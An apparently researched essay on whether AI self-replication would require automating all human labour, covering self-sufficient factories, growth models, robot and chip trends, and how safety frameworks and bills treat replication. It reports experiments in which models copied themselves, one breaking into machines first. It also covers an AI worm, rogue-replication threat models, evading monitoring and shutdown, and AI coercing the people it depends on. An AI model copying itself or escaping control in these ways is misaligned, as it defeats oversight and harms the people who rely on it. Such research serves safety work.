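An AI population without people could add copies for a while without new hardware, by making its code more efficient or training smaller models to imitate larger ones. Those savings would eventually run out. To grow further, it would need the whole supply chain from quartz mines to chip factories and data centres, along with power stations and robots to maintain it all.

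Each link in this chain depends on industries outside it. Lithography machines, which etch circuits onto chips, wear out, and replacing them takes metals, lenses and lorries. Clara Collier, who moderated a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, found it hard to separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. Over longer periods, the AI population would also have to cope with pollution from its own factories and with geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

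Different hardware could make the chain much shorter. Cotra suggests that AI might eventually run on microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such an AI would need no quartz mines or lorries. Bacteria already make everything that new bacteria need, though they can't do any human job. Whether industrial self-replication requires most human skills therefore depends on what the replicator is made of, and for AI that runs on chips like today's, it requires a great many of them.

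### Closure

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group worked out what a factory would need to copy itself on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the group's design, which starts with a 100-ton "seed" factory that works only with lunar materials. Von Neumann had assumed that his self-replicating machine would find its parts ready-made, but this factory would have to make them from soil. The group used the term "closure" for the question of whether a factory can supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs.

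Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide closure into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can make and assemble all its parts, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct the whole process. If operators on Earth ran the lunar factory by remote control, it could still copy its own machinery but would lack information closure. A factory with human staff would also lack information closure, but Freitas and Zachary note that it can replicate if the people are counted as part of it.

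Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which Freitas and Zachary cite, put achievable matter closure, the share of its own weight that a system can make, at 90–96%. The remaining 4–10% were "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which would come from Earth because they are light and hard to make. This was a sensible plan for a lunar factory, but closure by weight is a poor measure for AI. A system that made its own buildings, cables and robot arms but bought its chips might be 99% closed by weight and still be unable to make another copy without its suppliers.

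A designer who tries to close the gaps may open new ones, because each added machine has parts of its own. Suppose that a factory contains N kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds. The new kinds require more, and the total is

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. With 1,000 kinds of part to begin with, the total is 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary point out that it must end somewhere, because the world's industries already make all the machines that they use. They add that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

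The world economy, including its people, therefore already has closure. Labour-automating AI could by definition replace the people, so enough of it, with enough machines, could reproduce everything it runs on. This is the strongest link between the two abilities, but it guarantees success only at roughly the scale of the present economy. An AI with one secret factory would have to solve the lunar designers' problem of fitting the whole production chain into a small space.

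Materials pose a similar problem. If an element makes up a share O of the factory's mass and a share I of the soil, and the factory extracts a fraction E of what is there, then each kilogram of new factory requires

R = O / (E × I)

kilograms of soil. The designers assumed that E was 0.93. Lunar soil is about 6.8% aluminium, so a factory that was one-fifth aluminium would need about 3 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. It contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so a factory that was just 1% copper would need about 750.

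The study group found that a factory could reach 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Full closure required 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the same mixture of 84 elements as American industry. Going from 90% to full closure can therefore require far more soil than reaching 90%, but a designer who plans for full closure from the start can avoid much of the extra processing. The later engineering paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* also treats near-100% closure as the most critical issue, because the factory must make its tools as well as its parts.

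Growth would be fast once a factory reached closure. The seed would take a year to set up and could then make 100 tons of its own components a year. If each factory built one more per year, there would be 512 after ten years. Freitas and Zachary calculate that if the factories worked together on each new one, output could reach about a million tons a year in the same ten years. After 18 years it could exceed 4 billion tons a year, roughly all of human industry's output at the time. They call their figures crude estimates, and nobody has built such a factory.

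### When machines can make machines

Economists have asked a version of the same question, in which people are still alive and working but firms may no longer need them to make robots. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, call the requirement for this the self-replication condition. In their model, a robot factory combines ordinary machines with tasks that either people or robots can do. The condition holds if

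σ ≥ 1, or σ < 1 and ν > (1 − α)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here ν is the amount of the factory's work that one robot can do, α is the weight of machines in production, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra machines can make up for less work. If σ is 1 or more, enough machines can make up for almost any shortage of work, so even robots with a low ν are enough.

Ray and Mookherjee give an example in which α and σ are both 1/2, so ν must exceed 1/2. The reason is easiest to see if machines are unlimited, because one unit of work then produces two robots, and a robot that does ν units produces 2ν. The factory can go on without people if ν is 0.6, since each robot produces 1.2 more, but not if ν is 0.4, since each produces only 0.8.

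If one unit is the work one person does, the robots in this example need to be only slightly more than half as productive as people, and only at making robots, whereas labour-automating AI must match people on quality and cost in every job. By this measure, an economy could achieve industrial self-replication well before it automated all labour. However, the model assumes that robots can do every factory task at least badly, and real robots may be unable to do some at all.

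If the condition fails, people still have to help make robots, so robots become more expensive whenever wages rise, and workers keep a lasting share of national income (half, in the example). If it holds and some households save enough, income grows without limit, every growing industry moves towards full automation, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Wages need not fall when labor's share of income does. In the example, nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have robots do the same work, which is about 110 times the rent of a machine if ν is 0.6 and about 6 times if ν is 1. Better robots therefore lower the ceiling on wages. But Ray and Mookherjee also prove that all wages can rise forever if there are always some jobs in which people greatly outperform robots and workers can retrain for them at a limited cost. People could therefore earn more than ever even after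 machines could reproduce without human labor, so rising wages would not be evidence that self-replication was still far off.

In *Economic Black Holes and Labor Singularities*, Yano and Furukawa (2020) reach a bleaker result for AI that multiplies faster than the workforce. Workers crowd into the jobs they do best relative to AI, and if each kind of job can absorb only so many people, every worker eventually becomes unemployed. This result depends on the harsh assumption that workers beyond the limit produce nothing.

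Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what happens to growth. In the simplest case, machines substitute perfectly for people, and output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A can be read as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If society invests a share s of output and a fraction d of machines wears out each year, the growth rate that machines can sustain by themselves is

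sA − d

Suppose each machine can build half a machine a year, society invests half of its output in new machines, and a tenth of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year and doubles in under five years. If research let each machine build one machine a year, the stock would grow by 40% a year and double in just over two years. Today, by contrast, extra machines are of limited use without more workers or technology that makes workers more productive, and Trammell and Korinek put the growth of that technology at about 2% a year.

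Natural resources could slow this down, but Trammell and Korinek don't expect them to stop it soon. Resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use less than 1/5,000 as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. Even if land or minerals always received 5% of income, full automation would raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold, as long as technology kept improving.

### The last 1%

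These results require machines to be able to do without people, and being nearly able to is very different. Suppose that people once did all the work in an economy and that AI now does 99% of it. If every product still needs people for 1% of the work, and nothing can substitute for them, then output per person can rise at most a hundredfold, however many AI systems there are. In general, if people must do a share h of the work, the greatest possible rise is

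1 / h

If people must do 0.1% of the work, growth is limited to a thousandfold. If people aren't needed at all, growth depends instead on materials, energy and how fast machines can build machines.

An economy could automate 99% of its work and still have full employment, with people doing the remaining 1% in jobs such as carrying parts between machines.

Fixed proportions are a strict assumption, because customers can often switch to products that need less human work. Trammell and Korinek review a model that allows for this. If ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and is less than 1, the limit becomes

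(1 / h)^(1/(1 − ε))

If h is 1%, this is a hundredfold rise when ε is zero and a ten-thousandfold rise when ε is 1/2. An economy could therefore grow enough to transform the world without being completely automated.

If people vanished from the economy with fixed proportions, output would fall from 100 to zero rather than to 99, because all production depends on the missing 1%. Output would also fall to zero in the more flexible model as long as ε is below 1. An AI population could therefore be extremely productive with people and still die out soon after them.

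### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's three levels of automation, from a later post for Planned Obsolescence, measure this dependence by how much output an industry would lose without its people. Farming today would lose all of its output, since tractors need people to drive them. Cotra thinks that losing the machines instead would reduce the harvest by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because most of the output requires both people and machines.

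The figures below are illustrative, except that the first row follows the farming example. Output with both people and machines is 100.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Under 10 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 10 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 1 |

Industrial self-replication requires only adequacy in AI production, which for Cotra means everything from power stations to the makers of chip-making equipment.

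Cotra expects AI research to pass the three levels before AI production does. She thinks AI is already close to adequacy in research, and that parity might come a couple of years after adequacy and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would learn new skills, including how to control robots, from far less data. Automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in charge of them. Trammell and Korinek are less certain about the effects of automating research alone. They cite one estimate in which new ideas become harder to find so quickly that automated research could not sustain rapid growth by itself, although it could speed up the automation of everything else.

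She also claims that AI that had reached supremacy at the final level would be supreme at practically any physical goal whose achievement an outsider could check, because producing AI takes such a wide range of physical and scientific skills. Her examples include sending something into space, mining ore and terraforming a planet. If she is right, AI capable of industrial self-replication at this level would have nearly all the physical abilities needed to automate labour.

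The claim is convincing for goals that resemble the work of an industrial economy, but weaker for goals that involve living things. An alien could check whether a midwife had delivered a healthy baby or a farmer had raised a herd of cattle, but an AI population has no use for either. Cotra's route to supremacy helps answer this objection, since AI that had already surpassed people at research and learned quickly could presumably learn midwifery. The conclusion then depends on the AI's ability to learn rather than its ability to make chips. A system designed only to reproduce itself, like the lunar factory, might not be able to learn other work.

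Childcare is a harder case because an outsider could check that a child was fed and unhurt, but not so easily that she felt loved. Much of the job therefore falls outside Cotra's claim, but AI production doesn't require childcare skills. Trammell and Korinek report a conjecture by Korinek that people may stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI, even after full automation. Some of that demand would be for workers because they are human, which doesn't count against labour-automating AI. The rest would be for skills that an AI could lack and still make all the chips it needed.

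Trammell and Korinek also give a mathematical example of such an economy. Machines build all further machines without help, but consumer services still need people, and consumption is

C = ((1 − s)K)^α × L^(1 − α)

If α is 1/2, a hundredfold increase in machines raises consumption only tenfold, and labour's share of income stays at half. The machines still keep multiplying. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on a very particular formula, but it shows that industrial self-replication doesn't logically require the automation of all work. In practice, an AI that could run mines, power stations and chip factories without people could probably do most other jobs, or soon learn them.

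### When AI might stop needing people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee give very different forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Cotra puts the chance at more than 50% within ten years. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts it at less than 10% within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree much less about when AI will have the necessary cognitive abilities. Cotra recalls a post in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if that happened within ten years. Lee's doubts are mostly about the physical world, where he has repeatedly seen progress take longer than people expected. For example, Starship's delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them on a university campus six years earlier, but they still aren't everywhere.

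Hands are one of his main reasons. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Lee thinks today's robots come nowhere near this. Cotra suspects that poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful. The hardware is at least improving. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) describes a new robot hand, from a spin-off of the Chinese company AgiBot, as the first with touch sensing over its whole surface. It also reports that the spin-off has made more than 15,000 hands of various kinds. Both claims come from the manufacturer, and neither shows what a robot can do with the hand in a chip factory.

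Lee concedes that clumsy hands might matter less if robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. An AI population building its own factories would have even more freedom to design them around its robots' hands.

Repair may be the more serious obstacle. A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries, whereas Lee describes prototype robots that run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. To maintain 100 million robots that each lasted ten years, factories would have to make 10 million a year. If each robot lasted a week, they would have to make 5.2 billion a year. Wear reduces the number of working robots, just as takedowns reduce the number of unauthorised copies, so robots can sustain their numbers only if each one helps to build at least one more before it breaks down for good.

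Recent evidence on durability is mixed. According to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026), Tesla has begun building its Optimus robot on a production line and hopes to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. Elon Musk told investors that reliability remained a central obstacle, and this year's robots will stay inside the company for testing and data collection. Robots from Figure, another American company, worked for eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and took part in more than 30,000 vehicle production cycles. Eleven months is much better than a few days, but these robots worked alongside people, who could handle whatever the robots couldn't.

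### Robots and chips in late 2026

Lee thinks that once a humanoid robot has all the necessary abilities, it would take ten to twenty years to reach the 100 million or billion robots that might replace human workers. Shipments are still small but rising quickly. Companies shipped just over 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and its total for the first nine months passed 38,000, as reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

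The number of humanoid robots being shipped is uncertain. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites an industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half of the year, nearly twice Counterpoint Research's figure for the whole world.

On the lower count, companies will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026 if the last quarter matches the third. If shipments then doubled every year, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in 2036, around the end of Cotra's ten years. Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate such a trend once robot bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it has started, but did not agree that repair costs would fall as predictably. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, expect nearly unlimited demand for robots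 if they become able to do most manual work. Meeting that demand would still require factories and a supply of parts.

What the robots do matters as much as how many there are, because a robot that greets visitors adds to the shipment figures without bringing AI any closer to making its own chips. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data. Another 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots combined. Vedomosti reports that service work, such as greeting visitors at amusement parks, drove growth in the third quarter, while most factory and warehouse projects were still experimental.

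Chips are multiplying from a much larger base. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That would be roughly 200 virtual researchers for every humanoid shipped since the start of 2025, although AI can also control many machines that aren't humanoid. The stock of these chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. People still run the chip industry, so this growth shows how fast the hardware can multiply with human help. Cotra considers the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC the bottleneck and expects the shortage to give companies a strong reason to automate chip factories.

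### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee doubts that automation would relieve this bottleneck, because much of what chip workers contribute is tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience and seldom write down. For example, someone at a factory in Taiwan may know that a certain fault will appear unless one machine has particular settings. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

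Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating such valuable work is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI that learned quickly enough could work out the rest as a new employee would, by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. The first argument is stronger for chip factories, where profits are large, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, whose work may not repay the cost of collecting the data. Self-sufficiency would then depend on whether AI could learn the suppliers' work on the job before its spare parts ran out.

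This objection applies less to AI that could do every job, because it would already have the tacit knowledge those jobs require or could acquire it as fast as a new worker does. Lee's example is a reason to expect labour automation itself to come late.

### How many people AI still depends on

Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid and may do 95–99% of a job, so it will often make sense to hire a person to bring it parts and repair it. He therefore considers sales of humanoids the best warning sign, because only robots that can do any human job could take over the last 1% of the work. Cotra would count any automation that reduced the need for people, whatever the robots looked like.

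Trammell and Korinek's work suggests why firms might not stop at 99% automation. As an economy grows, wages rise, and robots that were once too expensive become worth building, even if they haven't improved. If the output of a huge automated factory depended on a few people who carried boxes, those people could demand very high pay, and their employer would pay a great deal for a robot to replace them. This makes full automation likely eventually, if it is technically possible, but we can't tell from this whether it will take ten years or fifty.

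In the meantime, the number of people AI depends on could fall a long way without reaching zero. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. She thinks a later AI population might need only thousands, who could be unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces following an AI's directions. Lee agrees that AI might run a society by directing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, but thinks it would need tens of millions of people. Mines, forests and telephone poles are scattered around the world, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

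Neither has a careful count of the people AI production still needs. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole production chain, identify the steps people still do, and track the number over time. Whether AI needs millions of people or thousands matters, even though it isn't self-sufficient in either case. An AI that needed millions would need the cooperation of something like a country, while one that needed a few thousand might be able to bribe or coerce them.

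## How safety frameworks treat the two abilities

AI companies test their strongest models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a safety framework, which is a company's promise to take stronger precautions if its models cross certain thresholds. In 2023 and 2024, the leading companies included self-replication among these thresholds. They have since moved away from it, mainly towards thresholds for automating AI research, which is one kind of paid work. This change is safe only if testing a model's ability to do AI research can substitute for testing its ability to replicate itself.

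### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for stronger safeguards if a model showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". Anthropic measured this with a set of tasks, and a model that succeeded on half of them overall would cross the threshold. The company apparently wanted a warning well before a model could survive outside the company's control.

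The tasks were only placeholders. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes Anthropic as saying that it later switched to other tests, which it thought better measured whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic admitted that one could read the policy as requiring an update before such a change. So while the policy named replication, the company was largely measuring the length of expert tasks a model could complete.

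In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but stronger safeguards would no longer follow automatically. The company also added a threshold for models that could automate AI research. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the new policy for ignoring the danger of a model stealing its own weights, apart from a remark in parentheses that replication might deserve attention. The old policy had aimed at containment, which means preventing the model from escaping as well as protecting it from thieves. The post concedes that the safeguards the old trigger would have activated included little containment.

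Protections against theft of a model's weights also do much to prevent the model from copying itself, but they may fail when the model has a legitimate reason to handle the weights, as in the earlier example of a developer with an all-AI staff.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed replication from the thresholds entirely. It relies heavily on regular risk reports, some with outside review. Anthropic (2026) said the version's general aims were to keep what had worked and to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same main parts. Anthropic can still discuss replication in a risk report, but without a threshold, no particular test result obliges it to act.

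### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked "model autonomy" as one of its main risks. The highest level of this risk included a model that could survive profitably and replicate in the wild with very little human instruction, which is close to self-funded replication.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for skills involved in self-replication. In one task, the model had to use a cloud computing account to set up an open language model that other programs could use. GPT-4o completed some steps but no full task in 100 trials. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o could automate AI research, and the model scored 95% on coding questions from the company's job interviews.

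These two scores don't show that GPT-4o was any more reliable at the interview questions than at replication. The 95% counts a question as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 3% chance of solving each question on a single attempt would score about 95% (1 − 0.97^100). Zero successes in 100 replication trials is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a new group of "research categories". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but "do not yet meet our criteria to be Tracked Categories". OpenAI promised to develop threat models (accounts of how an ability could lead to harm) and better tests for them. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category.

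According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Replication seems to meet some of these criteria easily. OpenAI had already measured parts of it in GPT-4o, and making copies that nobody can find is irreversible. Severity is more doubtful, because a copy that only sits on a server does little harm. If it breaks into a bank or helps somebody make a weapon, the harm comes from abilities that OpenAI already tracks under cybersecurity and biology. This is a reasonable defence of the change, but it overlooks that a dangerous AI is worse if nobody can switch it off.

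Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024) had the threshold that most closely matches self-funded replication. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would cross the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to keep additional copies of itself running on rented hardware. The framework described autonomy as a potential for misuse, so the company was considering people who might release such a model as well as models that might act unprompted.

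Google DeepMind's autonomy threshold lasted less than a year. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) organised thresholds around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, merged the company's treatment of misalignment with its treatment of machine-learning research, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The article describes the new version as an improvement but notes that it still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

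### Automating AI research instead

By April 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all covered the risk that AI might improve AI without people, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is a model that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. Like the definition of labour-automating AI, this threshold sets standards for quality and price, but only for one line of work.

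Labour-automating AI would cross such a threshold by definition. AI could also cross it without being able to do every human job, such as driving a lorry, but it would almost certainly have the skill for digital self-replication, because AI researchers spend much of their time getting models to run on new machines. A model far below the threshold may have the skill too, so falling short of it doesn't show that a model can't copy itself.

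The companies have good reason to care more about research than about copying. A developer that runs a million instances of its model gains little if the model can start another one, but a model that improves its successors makes every later instance more capable, which brings every other danger closer, including replication. Models may already be improving their successors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

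### Why METR put general autonomy first

METR did more than anyone to make replication a standard test, so its later priorities carry some weight. By March 2024, it had broadened its focus. An example testing protocol from METR (2024) was for AI systems that could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish on their own, whether or not the tasks involved replication.

That November, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examined what might happen if AI agents outside anyone's control began to multiply. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching thousands or millions of "human-equivalents", a measure of how many people's work they could do. PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, adds that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of them. METR nevertheless gave a specific threshold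 for this danger a lower priority than tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

An evaluator with limited staff gets more from a good test of general autonomy than from a threshold for rogue replication, even when it has found no decisive barrier to the danger. A rogue population of that size would have to earn or steal a great deal of money, deal with new defences and keep its computers hidden for months, and an agent that could do all this would do well on any such test. The same test would also help with dangers that involve no copying, such as an agent that sabotages its developer's research.

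### Whether one test can cover both

The argument for relying on a test of general ability depends on the assumption that replication becomes dangerous only when the AI is good at many other things. An AI that could copy itself but couldn't do even simple jobs would struggle to pay for its copies. It would probably try the same few methods on every machine, and defenders have dealt with worms like that since 1988. If this is right, the test will give warning in time, even if the model learned to copy itself long before.

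Whether a general capability test catches models that can copy themselves depends on where a company sets the threshold. In the Fudan experiment, only models that averaged more than 39 on LiveBench copied themselves, so a test with a low enough cutoff would have caught them all. That cutoff would also catch many models that nobody worries about, so companies set their thresholds much higher. The Fudan team's model with 14 billion weights copied itself in three of ten attempts, but it could not have replaced a research team. It would almost certainly have fallen short of Anthropic's checkpoint too, since even the best models of early 2025 succeeded only half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. Palisade's chain of four machines also ran on a small model, which fits on one graphics processor.

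Weak copies may also be harmful. The worm that Guan and colleagues built used a small model, yet it spread through over 60% of a test network because people had written a scaffold that made up for the model's weaknesses. Somebody who wants copies to spread can supply the aim, the scaffold and the first machine, leaving the model much less to do. Testing the model alone would underestimate this danger.

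Forgoing a separate test for replication looks fairly safe for a company that keeps its weights secret. Its models may have the skills to copy themselves years before they can obtain their own weights, and its precautions against theft apply in the meantime. A company that publishes its weights has no such protection and can't recall them if somebody later finds that the model replicates well, so it has the strongest reason to test replication separately before release.

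The frameworks bind only the companies that write them. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that copied themselves in both experiments, isn't among the twelve companies METR lists, and neither is the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2. Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all brought back their old thresholds, that would not directly affect the models that anyone can already download.

A replication threshold would be an even worse warning sign for the automation of work, because some of the Fudan systems copied themselves when AI could do hardly any whole jobs. A government that used replication to decide when to prepare for mass unemployment would have started years too early, and might have stopped taking the signal seriously by the time it needed to prepare.

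### The scientists' red line

The best-known international statement on replication is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and Western countries. It proposes that AI should not be able to copy or improve itself unless people both approve and help. This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

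The IDAIS statement requires human assistance as well as approval, so an AI that copies itself on a person's instructions but without help crosses the line. This happened in both the Palisade and Fudan experiments. The statement also concerns what an AI is "able" to do. If that refers to skill, labour-automating AI could not exist without crossing the line, because building new AI systems is one of the jobs it can do. If it also requires access and resources, a developer could prevent this by keeping the weights and spare computers out of the AI's reach. IDAIS wants developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the line, which would be very hard on the first reading and less hard, but still difficult, on the second.

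Crossing the red line has no legal consequences. IDAIS asked governments to register large models and training runs, and to bar countries from selling AI in global markets unless an international audit found that their laws enforced the red lines.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises evidence for governments and sets no limits of its own. It treats replication mainly as one way people might lose control of AI. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the report considers loss of control a risk if future systems can evade monitoring, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, but finds that current systems can't do these things well enough to pose that risk.

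### Laws and bills

At least one law in force, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists models copying themselves as an example of the "systemic risks" from general-purpose AI. The example appears in a recital, an introductory passage that explains the law but creates no duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them and report serious incidents, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so these duties can apply to the developer of a model that can't copy itself.

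In the United States, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a bill described by Rep. Sherman's office, would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology on how to monitor AI for self-replication, self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation, and how to prevent these traits. The research programme would not restrict a model found to have one of them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five of the six:

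- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- hacking into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

Self-replication isn't among these five, but the ban would cover some replicating systems for other reasons. Palisade's Qwen model broke into each machine before copying itself there, which would probably count as hacking. The Fudan systems had a passkey, so their copying would not count as hacking. Like the companies, Casar has since focused on AI that does AI research. Reason quotes him calling for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same.

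The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This limit, like the EU's, is a poor guide to which models can replicate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 27 billion weights, like the one in Palisade's chain, would therefore reach the limit only after about 62 trillion tokens:

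10^25 / (6 × 27 × 10^9) ≈ 6.2 × 10^13

A model with 14 billion weights would need about 119 trillion training tokens to reach the pause's compute limit. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Developers could therefore keep building models of this size during the pause, unless the models had one of the banned traits.

Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it as still in committee, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

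A British private member's bill has similar aims and even less chance of passing, because such bills rarely become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that its sponsor, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be capable of replicating itself. The bill's definition covers AI that could seriously damage national security by getting round or disabling the human authorities responsible, so a self-replicating AI would meet it only if it could also do this.

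These proposals give work less attention than replication. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) mentions risks to labour markets, but the programme it would set up at the Department of Energy is for evaluating advanced AI. The nearest thing to a legal limit on labour-automating AI is the definition of superintelligence in the American bill to ban it. As Stan describes it, a system can qualify by beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, among other ways. AI could do that without being able to do physical work such as plumbing, so the ban would apply well before AI could do every job. The exact wording could matter, though, because an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. An AI that did every job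 exactly as well as people, and more cheaply, would meet that earlier definition, but on a strict reading it would not beat human performance.
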